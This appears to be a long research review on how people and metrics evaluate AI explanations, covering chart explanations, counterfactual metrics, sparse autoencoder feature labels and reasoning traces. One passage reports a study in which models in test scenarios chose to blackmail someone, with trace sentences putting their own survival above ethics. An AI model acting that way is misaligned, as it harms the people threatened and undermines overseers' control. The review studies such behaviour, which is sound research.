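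In interviews with nine people, four used the chart to work out what an applicant should change. One reasoned that because three facts had lowered the score, their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. But a high value can also lower a score, as a high number of loans might. All nine tried to use the curves to work out which facts had mattered most to the current score, but the curves don't show this.

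The researchers then gave 316 people ten questions about either the chart or the curves. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Before the test, some participants had practised with a chatbot that told them when the explanation could not answer their question. Others had practised with a chatbot that also showed them an explanation that could.

| Help during practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
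|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose on questions that the chart could answer, from 67.6% without help to 79.2% with the first chatbot and 80.4% with the second. The improvement therefore did not come only from people choosing "cannot tell" more often.

The ratings barely reflected these gains. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. People whose chatbot only pointed out the chart's limits understood the chart better than people who had no help, but rated it as less detailed, presumably because they had learned how much it left out. Xuan and colleagues recommend that studies include unanswerable questions with a "cannot tell" option.

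Incorrect explanations can also leave people with mistaken ideas that persist after the AI's help ends. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify architectural styles, some of them with an AI's help. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people did worse when they later worked alone. Testing people only while the AI was helping them would have missed this harm.

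### Can computed scores replace ratings?

Researchers also score explanations by formula, which avoids having to decide how to word a question. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. For example, the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if its odour had been different. The metrics included the number of features changed and the size of the changes.

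Liedeker and colleagues found that only one metric correlated significantly with people's combined ratings of 85 explanations of decisions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The metric, called the "trust score", measures how much closer the altered example is to known members of its new category than to those of any other. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Some relationships also changed direction between topics. For example, explanations whose changed features were less related to one another received lower ratings for mushrooms but higher ratings for obesity.

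With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so weaker relationships may exist. A mismatch between ratings and metric scores also doesn't show that the metrics are at fault. People answered five questions, on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, but a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in their answers, so they may have been giving much the same overall impression each time. The study did not test whether explanations with high ratings or high metric scores helped people with any task.

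### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. The researcher has to specify the possible actions, the possible facts and how good each action is given each fact. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. The best policy is therefore to order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5.

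Suppose, for example, that half the patients have a 70% chance of disease and the other half have a 10% chance, which makes 40% overall. A doctor who couldn't tell the groups apart should never order a biopsy, and would average 0.5. An ideal doctor who could tell them apart would order biopsies only for the high-risk patients, and would average (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. The most anyone could gain from the patients' information is therefore 0.1.

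Suppose real doctors, without an explanation, order biopsies for 80% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones. They average 0.56, so an explanation can add at most 0.04. If an explanation changes these rates to 90% and 5%, the average rises to 0.58, which is half of the possible gain.

Guo and colleagues call these quantities the theoretic value (0.1), the human-complementary value (0.04) and the behavioural value (0.02). They also prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's answer has no value to an ideal decision-maker, who could already extract everything useful from the input. Such an explanation can help people only because they miss some of the useful information in the input.

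Comparing the three values helps explain why a study found no benefit. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so researchers could have predicted the result from a small pilot without explanations.

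In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Studies that measure performance therefore need to include a meaningless explanation for comparison, as much as studies that measure satisfaction do.

This approach works only if the researcher can establish the right answer and put a value on each outcome. Few tasks are suitable. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) examined 53 datasets used in research on explaining language models. They recommended only four for such studies, because the others lacked a realistic use, were too easy for people, carried little risk or had other problems. They tested one of the four, in which people checked legal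 claims against a contract, and found that neither highlights nor influential training examples improved decisions.

### When satisfaction is the right measure

Sometimes the researcher wants to know about the user's experience. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants reassurance that a drug recommended by software treats their illness but has no interest in its chemistry. Testing the patient's knowledge of chemistry would measure something they didn't want to learn. If two accurate explanations would lead the patient to do the same thing, it makes sense to choose the one that patients find more satisfying.

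Ratings can also help predict whether people will use an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that trust and preference may indicate whether people will pay attention to an AI and follow its advice. An explanation that improves decisions in a paid experiment doesn't help people who find it so tiresome that they switch it off. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend using ratings alongside performance measures.

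There is less reason to rely on satisfaction ratings when users depend on an explanation to notice mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong. In the drug example, a hospital can use satisfaction ratings to choose which explanation to print on the leaflet, but the ratings don't measure whether patients would notice that the software had recommended the wrong drug.

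## What do human ratings show about a model's internal features?

Researchers can check a description of an internal feature more directly than most other explanations. If a feature is labeled "calendar dates", they can run the model on new text and see whether the feature activates when a date appears. Many studies still rely on ratings of how sensible a feature looks, and those ratings depend on which texts the raters see.

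### How researchers find and label a feature

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning, because many concepts share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler program that researchers train to rebuild the list from a few recurring patterns, called features.

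Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, worked with a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token. The standard autoencoder they describe has two parts. An encoder turns the 2,048 numbers into 16,384 scores, keeps the highest (for example, the top 64) and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's own fixed pattern of 2,048 numbers and adds up the results. In symbols,

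z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b,

where x is the original list, z holds the scores, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and W₁, W₂ and b are values learned in training. Training makes the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible. A feature's score in z is its activation. Nothing in this process requires a feature to mean anything to people, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

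To describe what a feature responds to, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect passages in which the feature is active. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two million tokens and took 15 passages per feature, strongest first, with the activating words marked. For one feature, the marked words included "round", describing a bowl and an itchy skin bump, and "circular", describing a cross section. A language model summarised the passages as words describing round or circular shapes. A second language model, given only this description and 15 new texts, had to pick out the texts that should activate the feature. The feature's score was the share of the 15 texts that the second model judged correctly. Human annotators followed similar instructions, except that each person wrote the description and then made the predictions.

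The activating passages serve as worked examples. Each has an answer, the marked word, and the rater has to infer the rule behind the answers. Unlike the scored explanations in earlier sections, these answers are measurements, so the researcher can't get them wrong but still chooses which ones to show. Jin and colleagues' instructions also contained four sample descriptions, such as "This neuron activates on the word 'knows' in rhetorical questions", which suggest how specific a description should be and how to phrase it.

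Researchers choose the passages in different ways. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) took the ten passages with the strongest activations and five others, favouring stronger activations, and kept only ten tokens on either side of the activating word. Shi and colleagues kept passages with an activation above 15, took at most two per activating word, and dropped any feature with fewer than four passages. When they raised the cut-off, fewer features remained and the average interpretability score rose. Some of that increase may come from losing the weaker features, but a researcher can still improve an autoencoder's score by raising the cut-off, without changing the autoencoder.

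### Patterns that depend on the examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading the strongest examples can be. Their study predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, so they examined neurons, which are single entries in BERT's list of numbers. They ranked sentences by the activity of neuron 221 and read the top ones. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from online novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

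Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how they had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
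| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the numbers in BERT's list, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. Annotators still found patterns in random directions as often as in real neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so that the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers a narrow range of language, so a different group of similar sentences appears at the far end in each dataset. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

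These percentages don't carry over to features from sparse autoencoders, because those features are not random directions and most are inactive on most text. The examples can still mislead. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for which the website Neuronpedia offered 45 activating passages, most of them marking the English word "the". When they tested nearly every token in the model's vocabulary, the strongest responses included "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "Nella", which means "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic and other languages also activated the feature. Someone who read only the 45 passages could reasonably have labelled it "the".

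Activating passages also can't show when a feature fails to respond. To test for this, Tian and colleagues measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates on texts similar to its known examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. They left out the feature's description because, in early trials, descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the descriptions were sometimes too general.

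Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a prediction test like Jin and colleagues', 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, activating on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. A person reading the examples for one of these features might call it "requests for harmful information" and assume that it detects such requests in general, when it misses at least half of them.

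To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people rate texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its known examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as "weakly related" or "unrelated". The raters therefore agreed that the features should have responded to the texts that failed to activate them.

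Feature absorption is one known reason a feature can be inactive on words that fit its description. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S is inactive on "short" and "small" because more specific features activate on them instead. Training encourages this because one specific feature can represent what would otherwise take two, which leaves room for other features among the 64. If neither word appears in the activating passages, a rater can't notice that the feature misses them.

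### Rating a pattern or predicting activations

The two usual procedures ask different things of a rater. Shi and colleagues' rubric asks how consistent the activating passages are:

- 5: a clear pattern with no exceptions
- 4: a clear pattern with one or two exceptions
- 3: a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions
- 2: a broad theme without much structure
- 1: no discernible pattern

The prediction test asks whether a description lets somebody tell which unseen texts will activate the feature.

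A rater can give a rubric score without finding the right pattern. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a language model labelled a feature "enumeration or distribution". The accompanying explanation mentions "each", "neither", "all" and "both", and lists no exceptions. But the marked words in the three printed passages are "next", "on" and "onto", all in phrases about moving on to something else. The model may have been given other passages that fit its label better. If not, a prediction test would probably have exposed the mistake, because someone looking for lists would have picked the wrong texts.

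A rater using the rubric also sees only passages in which the feature is active. A feature can therefore earn a 5 even if it responds to only one in three mentions of a date. A feature that responds to dates and many other things can also earn a 5 if the passages that activate it most strongly all contain dates.

Prediction tests include texts that don't activate the feature, but these are often easy to rule out. In the example for the "round" feature, most of them are about unrelated subjects such as Facebook or a beheading. Only one looks difficult, a text about the "eleventh round" of a sports competition, which uses the word in a different sense. If nearly all the inactive texts are unrelated, a description that is much too broad will still score well. The tests also rarely include texts that a feature should respond to but doesn't, which is how Tian and colleagues' 82 features could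 score 0.9 or more.

Liu and colleagues' automated system makes the test harder. For each description, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some near misses that shouldn't. If a is the share of the intended texts that activate the feature and b is the share of near misses that don't, the score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either share is low. For example, if a feature described as responding to "vehicles" activates on 90% of texts about trucks and cars but also on half of the near misses, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5/1.4 = 0.64.

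Prediction scores also need a baseline. If five of the 15 texts activate a feature, a rater who predicts that none do is right about the other ten and scores 0.67. A score of 0.8 is only 0.13 above that.

### Do language models judge features as people do?

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models score them, and ask people to check a sample.

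Shi and colleagues had people and GPT-4o score 100 features using the same passages and scoring prompt. People and GPT-4o put nearly the same shares of features into each of three categories, and most of their scores on the five-point scale were less than two points apart.

Neither result establishes that people and GPT-4o agreed about particular features. Two raters who each call half the features "low-level" could disagree about every one. The scores were also high, averaging above 4.4 for this autoencoder, so most pairs of scores would be close by chance. If two raters independently gave 60% of features a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, their scores would differ by less than two points on 88% of features. Shi and colleagues do not report how often people and GPT-4o gave identical scores, so we can't calculate kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

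*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check with the same five levels and 100 features, and did report this figure. The human and GPT-4o scores were identical for 91% of features, one point apart for 7% and two points apart for 2%. If the scores were spread 60%, 30% and 10%, as in the invented example above, chance agreement would be 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.46, and kappa would be about 0.83.

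Jin and colleagues had three annotators repeat the whole procedure for 30 features. Each annotator made 450 predictions, 15 per feature, and on average 97.3% matched those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Jin and colleagues don't report how many of the texts activated the features. If a third did, and the annotators and the model each picked about a third, chance agreement would be (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56 and kappa would be 0.94. If only one text in 15 did, and they picked texts at about that rate, kappa would be 0.78 with the same 97.3% agreement.

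The correlation between feature scores based on people's predictions and those based on GPT-5-mini's was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86. Most features probably scored close to the maximum, since the average score from GPT-5-mini's predictions was about 0.92 for both kinds of autoencoder in the sample. When scores are this close together, a few mistakes can change the order of the features. GPT-5-mini is therefore a better substitute for people in estimating an average score than in deciding which of two good features is clearer.

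Liu and colleagues asked for a more demanding judgment. Their system describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers who specialise in such features rated how plausible the proposed connection was for each of 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's. Counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, one researcher agreed with the system on 38 features and the other on 37.

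The specialists agreed with each other on 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. That kappa implies a chance agreement of (0.925 − 0.826)/(1 − 0.826) = 0.57. If the system passed about as many features as the specialists did, its kappa was 0.88 with one specialist and 0.83 with the other.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, annotators and GPT-5-mini | 97.3% | 0.56 (assumed) | 0.94 |
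| Zeng and colleagues, people and GPT-4o | 91.0% | 0.46 (assumed) | 0.83 |
| Liu and colleagues, first specialist and system | 95.0% | 0.57 (inferred) | 0.88 |
| Liu and colleagues, second specialist and system | 92.5% | 0.57 (inferred) | 0.83 |

Agreement is high in every row, even after the correction for chance. But the samples are small, so with 38 matches out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Liu and colleagues also gave the same evidence and scoring rules to a second language model, which agreed with the first on only 80.4% of pass decisions about these connections, in a larger set of features.

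### Agreement under one rubric

These checks show that a language model can apply a procedure much as people do, but not that the procedure measures what it should. Shi and colleagues gave their raters and GPT-4o the same passages and rubric. The rubric leaves out how often a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label, so both could give a 5 to a feature that misses most of that text.

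Shared mistakes seem to be common in Jin and colleagues' data. GPT-5-mini's predictions were wrong about 8% of the time on average. If that rate also held for the 30 features in the human check, annotators who were always right would have disagreed with the model on about 8% of the texts. The annotators disagreed with it on only 2.7%, so they must have made the same wrong prediction as the model on at least 5% of the texts, which is about two-thirds of the model's errors. The annotators and the model had read the same 15 activating passages, so they may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from them.

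Testing the rubric requires evidence from outside it. Researchers could give some raters a different rubric and see whether the ranking of autoencoders changes, or compare the scores with something the rubric doesn't mention, such as sensitivity. Tian and colleagues compared prediction scores with sensitivity and found a correlation of only 0.24.

Published scores give a rough hint of how unstable such rankings can be. In Shi and colleagues' tests, their own autoencoder, RouteSAE, averaged above 4.4, while a standard one called TopK fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active features increased. Zeng and colleagues retrained both on the same language model and used a prompt with the same five levels but different feature categories. RouteSAE then led by only 4.25 to 4.15. With 100 features per autoencoder and a standard deviation of, say, 0.8 points, the margin of error on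 that difference is about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The trained autoencoders, the prompt and the sample all differed between the two studies, so we can't tell which narrowed the gap.

### Do features with high scores prove useful?

One use for features is steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature while the model is writing in order to change what it writes. They add the feature's pattern to the model's internal list of numbers:

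new x = x + α × m × v,

where v is the feature's pattern, m is a typical size for it, such as its highest activation, and α sets the strength. Strengthening a "cake" feature should make the model write about cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models to see whether the autoencoders with clearer features were better for steering. They measured interpretability with the prediction test. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. Language models made all these judgments, so the study bears on human ratings only as far as human and model judgments agree.

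The autoencoders' rankings for interpretability and steering were weakly related. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If you picked two autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would be better for steering about 65% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but among the selected features, interpretability scores were no longer related to how well steering worked.

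Liu and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, while steering depends on the text that the feature promotes. The researchers had good descriptions of both for 215 features, and in 70.7% of these the two descriptions differed in meaning. One feature responds to tourism, but strengthening it promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A rater who labels that feature "progress" has described the activating passages correctly, but the label would be a poor guide to steering.

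The 70.7% figure is less certain than the individual cases. A language model helped classify the features as having the same meaning, a related meaning or no clear connection, and the two specialists agreed with each other on only 70% of these classifications.

### Comparing features with human labels

Another approach avoids ratings of features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels that people had already given to images. They studied image models, not language models. For an attribute such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three features that were active on images of birds with that attribute and inactive on the rest. This method penalises poor sensitivity, because a feature scores lower for every bird with a striped belly that it misses.

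Klotz and colleagues also checked whether each measure distinguished a trained autoencoder from an untrained one and from random activations. Their matching score fell sharply for both. An existing measure, based on the similarity among images that activate a feature, hardly changed. Its designers didn't intend it for whole autoencoders, and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features. Still, as with Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions, similarity among the activating examples was poor evidence that training had found anything.

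Features that matched a label did not always track the attribute it named. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as making a solid breast spotted, and checked whether the matched features responded. For one type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, label matching improved with size up to a point, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply as size increased. A feature might match "spotted breast" because it responds to something that often accompanies spots, such as the bird's surroundings.

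This method also depends on instructions. Annotators label only the attributes they are asked about, so a feature for an unlisted attribute can't match any label, even if a person reading the feature's examples would clearly recognize it.

### What "80% of features are interpretable" must specify

A percentage of this kind has no fixed meaning until the researcher states:

- which features they counted, and which they excluded beforehand;
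- which texts they searched, and how they chose the ones to show;
- whether raters judged a pattern, predicted activations or did something else, and what score counted as interpretable;
- who or what did the judging, with which instructions and sample descriptions;
- what random directions, an untrained autoencoder or uninformed guesses would score;
- whether "interpretable" covers only the texts that activate a feature, or also the similar texts that should activate it and its effect on what the model writes.

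A count of "interpretable features" may involve no human ratings. Shi and colleagues counted every feature with at least four passages above the activation cut-off, without anyone reading the passages. RouteSAE had more than 4,000 such features and TopK more than 3,000. When Zeng and colleagues retrained both and applied the same rule, TopK had slightly more, with 2,916 to RouteSAE's 2,784. They attribute RouteSAE's low count to a difference in how it had trained, which may be right.

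The choice of which features to include can change the percentage severalfold. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from one large autoencoder. They excluded those with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own passages, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had a prediction score of at least 0.9, which is 65% of the remaining features but only 13% of the original sample. Neither percentage measures how many of the excluded features people could have understood.

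A missing comparison can be just as misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern for 80% of the BERT neurons they examined and 82% of the random directions. Without the result for random directions, the 80% would have looked like a discovery about BERT.

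## What do ratings of a model's reasoning text measure?

Researchers must describe a feature in words before anyone can judge it, but a reasoning trace is already text. It often reads like someone thinking aloud, so raters can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. In studies, raters gave some traces nearly full marks for clarity and completeness, but did little better than guessing when asked which sentences affected what the model wrote next.

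### Easy to follow, poor for training

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked whether the reasoning traces people find easiest to follow are also the best for training other models. They used questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, which employed him from 1964 to 1975.

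Bhambri and colleagues compared four kinds of trace:

- the long original traces of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model;
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations of the answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's traces;
- "correct traces", which a program assembled by naming the relation between the dates and copying out the fact that answers the question.

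Each kind had its own group of 25 raters, and all the groups saw the same five questions and answers. After each question, raters scored six statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5, and at the end they reported how demanding the task had been. The study almost certainly had 100 participants. The paper's introduction mentions 125 in five groups, but its abstract gives 100, and its methods and results cover only four groups. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer paper by the same three researchers, also gives 100.

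| Question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, because medians of whole-number ratings wouldn't have such decimals. R1's traces scored significantly lower than each of the other kinds on every quality the statements covered.

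The researchers also trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. R1's traces produced the most accurate version of three of the four models. The correct traces were among the least effective, so someone who chose training data by these ratings would have started with one of the worst kinds. Ratings may differ for mathematics or code, because the questions in this study were simple enough for anyone to check.

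### "Faithfulness" that raters can see on the page

Bhambri and colleagues labelled two of their six statements "faithfulness":

- "There were no major gaps or missing reasoning steps in the reasoning."
- "The reasoning is consistent with the facts or evidence provided in the context."

Raters can answer the first question by looking for jumps in the argument and the second by comparing the trace with the listed facts. Both questions are reasonable, but neither is about faithfulness, which is whether the trace matches what the model computed.

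Raters gave the correct traces the highest scores on both statements, although a program had written these traces, so they could not describe how any model reached its answer. The traces scored 4.86 for helping to explain why the model had reached its conclusion. The instructions described the reasoning as a step-by-step account of how the model arrived at its answer, and nothing on the page gave raters reason to doubt that.

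A trace can also fail to support the answer that follows it. In one example from the longer paper, the researchers trained a Llama model on deliberately wrong traces paired with right answers. When asked about the man at Haigazian University, the model cited his job at an air force college in 1959 and then correctly named the museum. That fact was in the passage, so a rater could call the trace consistent with the evidence and still mark it down for a missing step. Neither score would show how the model found the museum. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites other studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers.

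"Completeness" and "consistency with the given facts" would be more accurate names for what the two statements measure. The names matter because other researchers have begun to use the same framework. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a way of training models to call software functions, such as a weather service that accepts locations only in the form "City, State". The method rewards a model for stating the required format, explaining how to convert the user's words into it, and giving the final value.

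Eight evaluators each assessed five tasks, with traces from four versions of a small Llama model:

| Quality | R2IF | ToolRL (an earlier method) | Reward for correct calls only | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 4.85 | 2.88 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.83 | 3.30 | 2.73 | 3.15 |
| Interpretability | 4.80 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 2.65 | 2.28 | 2.78 |

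Cheng and colleagues call these results "direct evidence" that their method makes reasoning traces more interpretable. The differences in ratings are large and statistically significant, so the evaluators clearly preferred the new traces. But the method had trained the model to spell out each step, which raters looking for missing steps would reward. The averages are also what one would expect if every evaluator had rated all four versions. If so, they may have guessed which version was new.

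In a separate test in the same paper, the researchers gave each trace to another model and measured whether that model then called the right function more often. With R2IF's traces, the second model's success rate rose by 5 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by 28 on another. R2IF still did better than the other three versions on both benchmarks, so it ranked first in both the test and the ratings. But ratings close to 5 gave little hint that the traces could make another model so much worse at the task. This test measures how useful a trace is to a second model, so it doesn't establish faithfulness either.

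### Which earlier sentence mattered?

A more direct approach is to ask people questions about the model whose answers researchers can check. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed people part of a reasoning trace and asked which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. The traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, which had both solved 15 school mathematics problems.

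To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. The deleted sentence counted as an influence if a language model judged that the new sentence's meaning had clearly changed from the old one's.

Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced what the AI wrote. The instructions stayed on the screen and told participants to choose the sentence whose removal, with all others unchanged, would make the AI write something significantly different. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

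In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. Slightly simplified, its trace ran as follows:

1. (A) James is doing sprints, right?
2. (B) He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
3. I need to find the total for the week.
4. (C) Let me break this down step by step.
5. (D) First, I should be clear about the parts of the problem.
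6. He does three sprints each session, three times a week.

The next sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." According to the hint, it would have begun "So first, maybe I should find" without the influential sentence.

The correct answer is C, a stock phrase with no information about James. B is the obvious choice because it contains the figure of 60 metres, but the model could also get that figure from the original problem, which was still in its input. Someone who relied on the hint might choose D, since "So first" looks like a replacement for the missing "First".

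The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions and could earn a bonus for doing well. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question were no more accurate, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference.

Participants often agreed on the wrong sentence. On half the questions, at least 50% chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract says 42%). They did better when one calculation used the result of another. For example, most people saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" depended on the sentence that calculated the 16. In a problem about the price of glasses, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" near the end of its calculation. Most people chose a sentence about the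 discount, but the influential sentence was the first one in the trace, "Okay, let's see."

Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. All 80 people saw the same 50 questions, so that difference is less certain than it would be if each answer came from a separate question. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of, say, 25 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the full set and 10 for half of it. A different set of 50 questions could then have put the overall average at or below chance, or above 35%, but participants were far from reliable in either case.

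### Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model

Levy and colleagues had the model choose the most likely continuation every time, so that random variation could not affect the result. But this can make a tiny influence look decisive. Suppose the model would write "Wait, is that right?" with a probability of 51% and "Therefore" with 49%, and deleting an earlier sentence reverses these figures. The output changes completely, although each probability has moved by only two points. If a deletion instead lowered the probability of "Wait, is that right?" from 95% to 55%, the output would stay the same and the deleted sentence would not count as an influence.

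Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that when they removed a sentence from a model's reasoning trace, the model often repeated the idea later. The researchers therefore generated many continuations and looked at those in which the idea never returned. They applied this method to test scenarios in which models decided to blackmail someone, for example by threatening to expose an affair.

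Some of these traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Such sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. When the researchers replaced a sentence without checking whether its idea came back, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

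Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define importance by how much a step changes the chance of reaching the final answer. They stop the trace just before a step, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original trace. Then they do the same from just after the step. The step's importance is

A = Q − V,

where V is the share of matching answers before the step and Q is the share after it.

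In a trace about a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that its setup might contain an error and that it would check again. This had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and found a wrong sign. That step raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, which gave it an importance of 0.42. Both steps begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and express doubt. The second is more specific, which might help a careful reader, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone that the suspicion was right.

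This measure and the deletion test can disagree. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model solves a logic problem every time, wherever it restarts. A step that evaluates part of the expression may be necessary, but its importance is zero because the model would have solved the problem anyway. The same may apply to James's sprints. R1 and Qwen-3 solved all the problems in Levy and colleagues' study, so they would probably have reached the same total with or without "Let me break this down step by step." If so, none of the four options mattered to the final answer, and the question had no correct choice under this definition.

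The instructions specified exactly which kind of influence participants should look for, so a vague question doesn't explain their poor predictions. But Levy and colleagues tried only one set of instructions and one definition of influence. They showed that people are poor at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence. People might be better at recognising a step that changes the final answer, but these studies didn't test that.

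### A better instruction for AI judges

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise important steps, using two different instructions. Four Qwen models acted as judges and read the problem, the correct answer and the whole trace. They had to find "consequential" steps, which change the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, on traces from a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

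Under one instruction, a judge estimated the chance of reaching the final answer after each step, and the researchers calculated the difference between consecutive estimates. Under the other, the judge rated the step's importance directly. In this second instruction, the researchers also warned the judge that most steps are routine and told it to consider how likely the answer was before and after the step.

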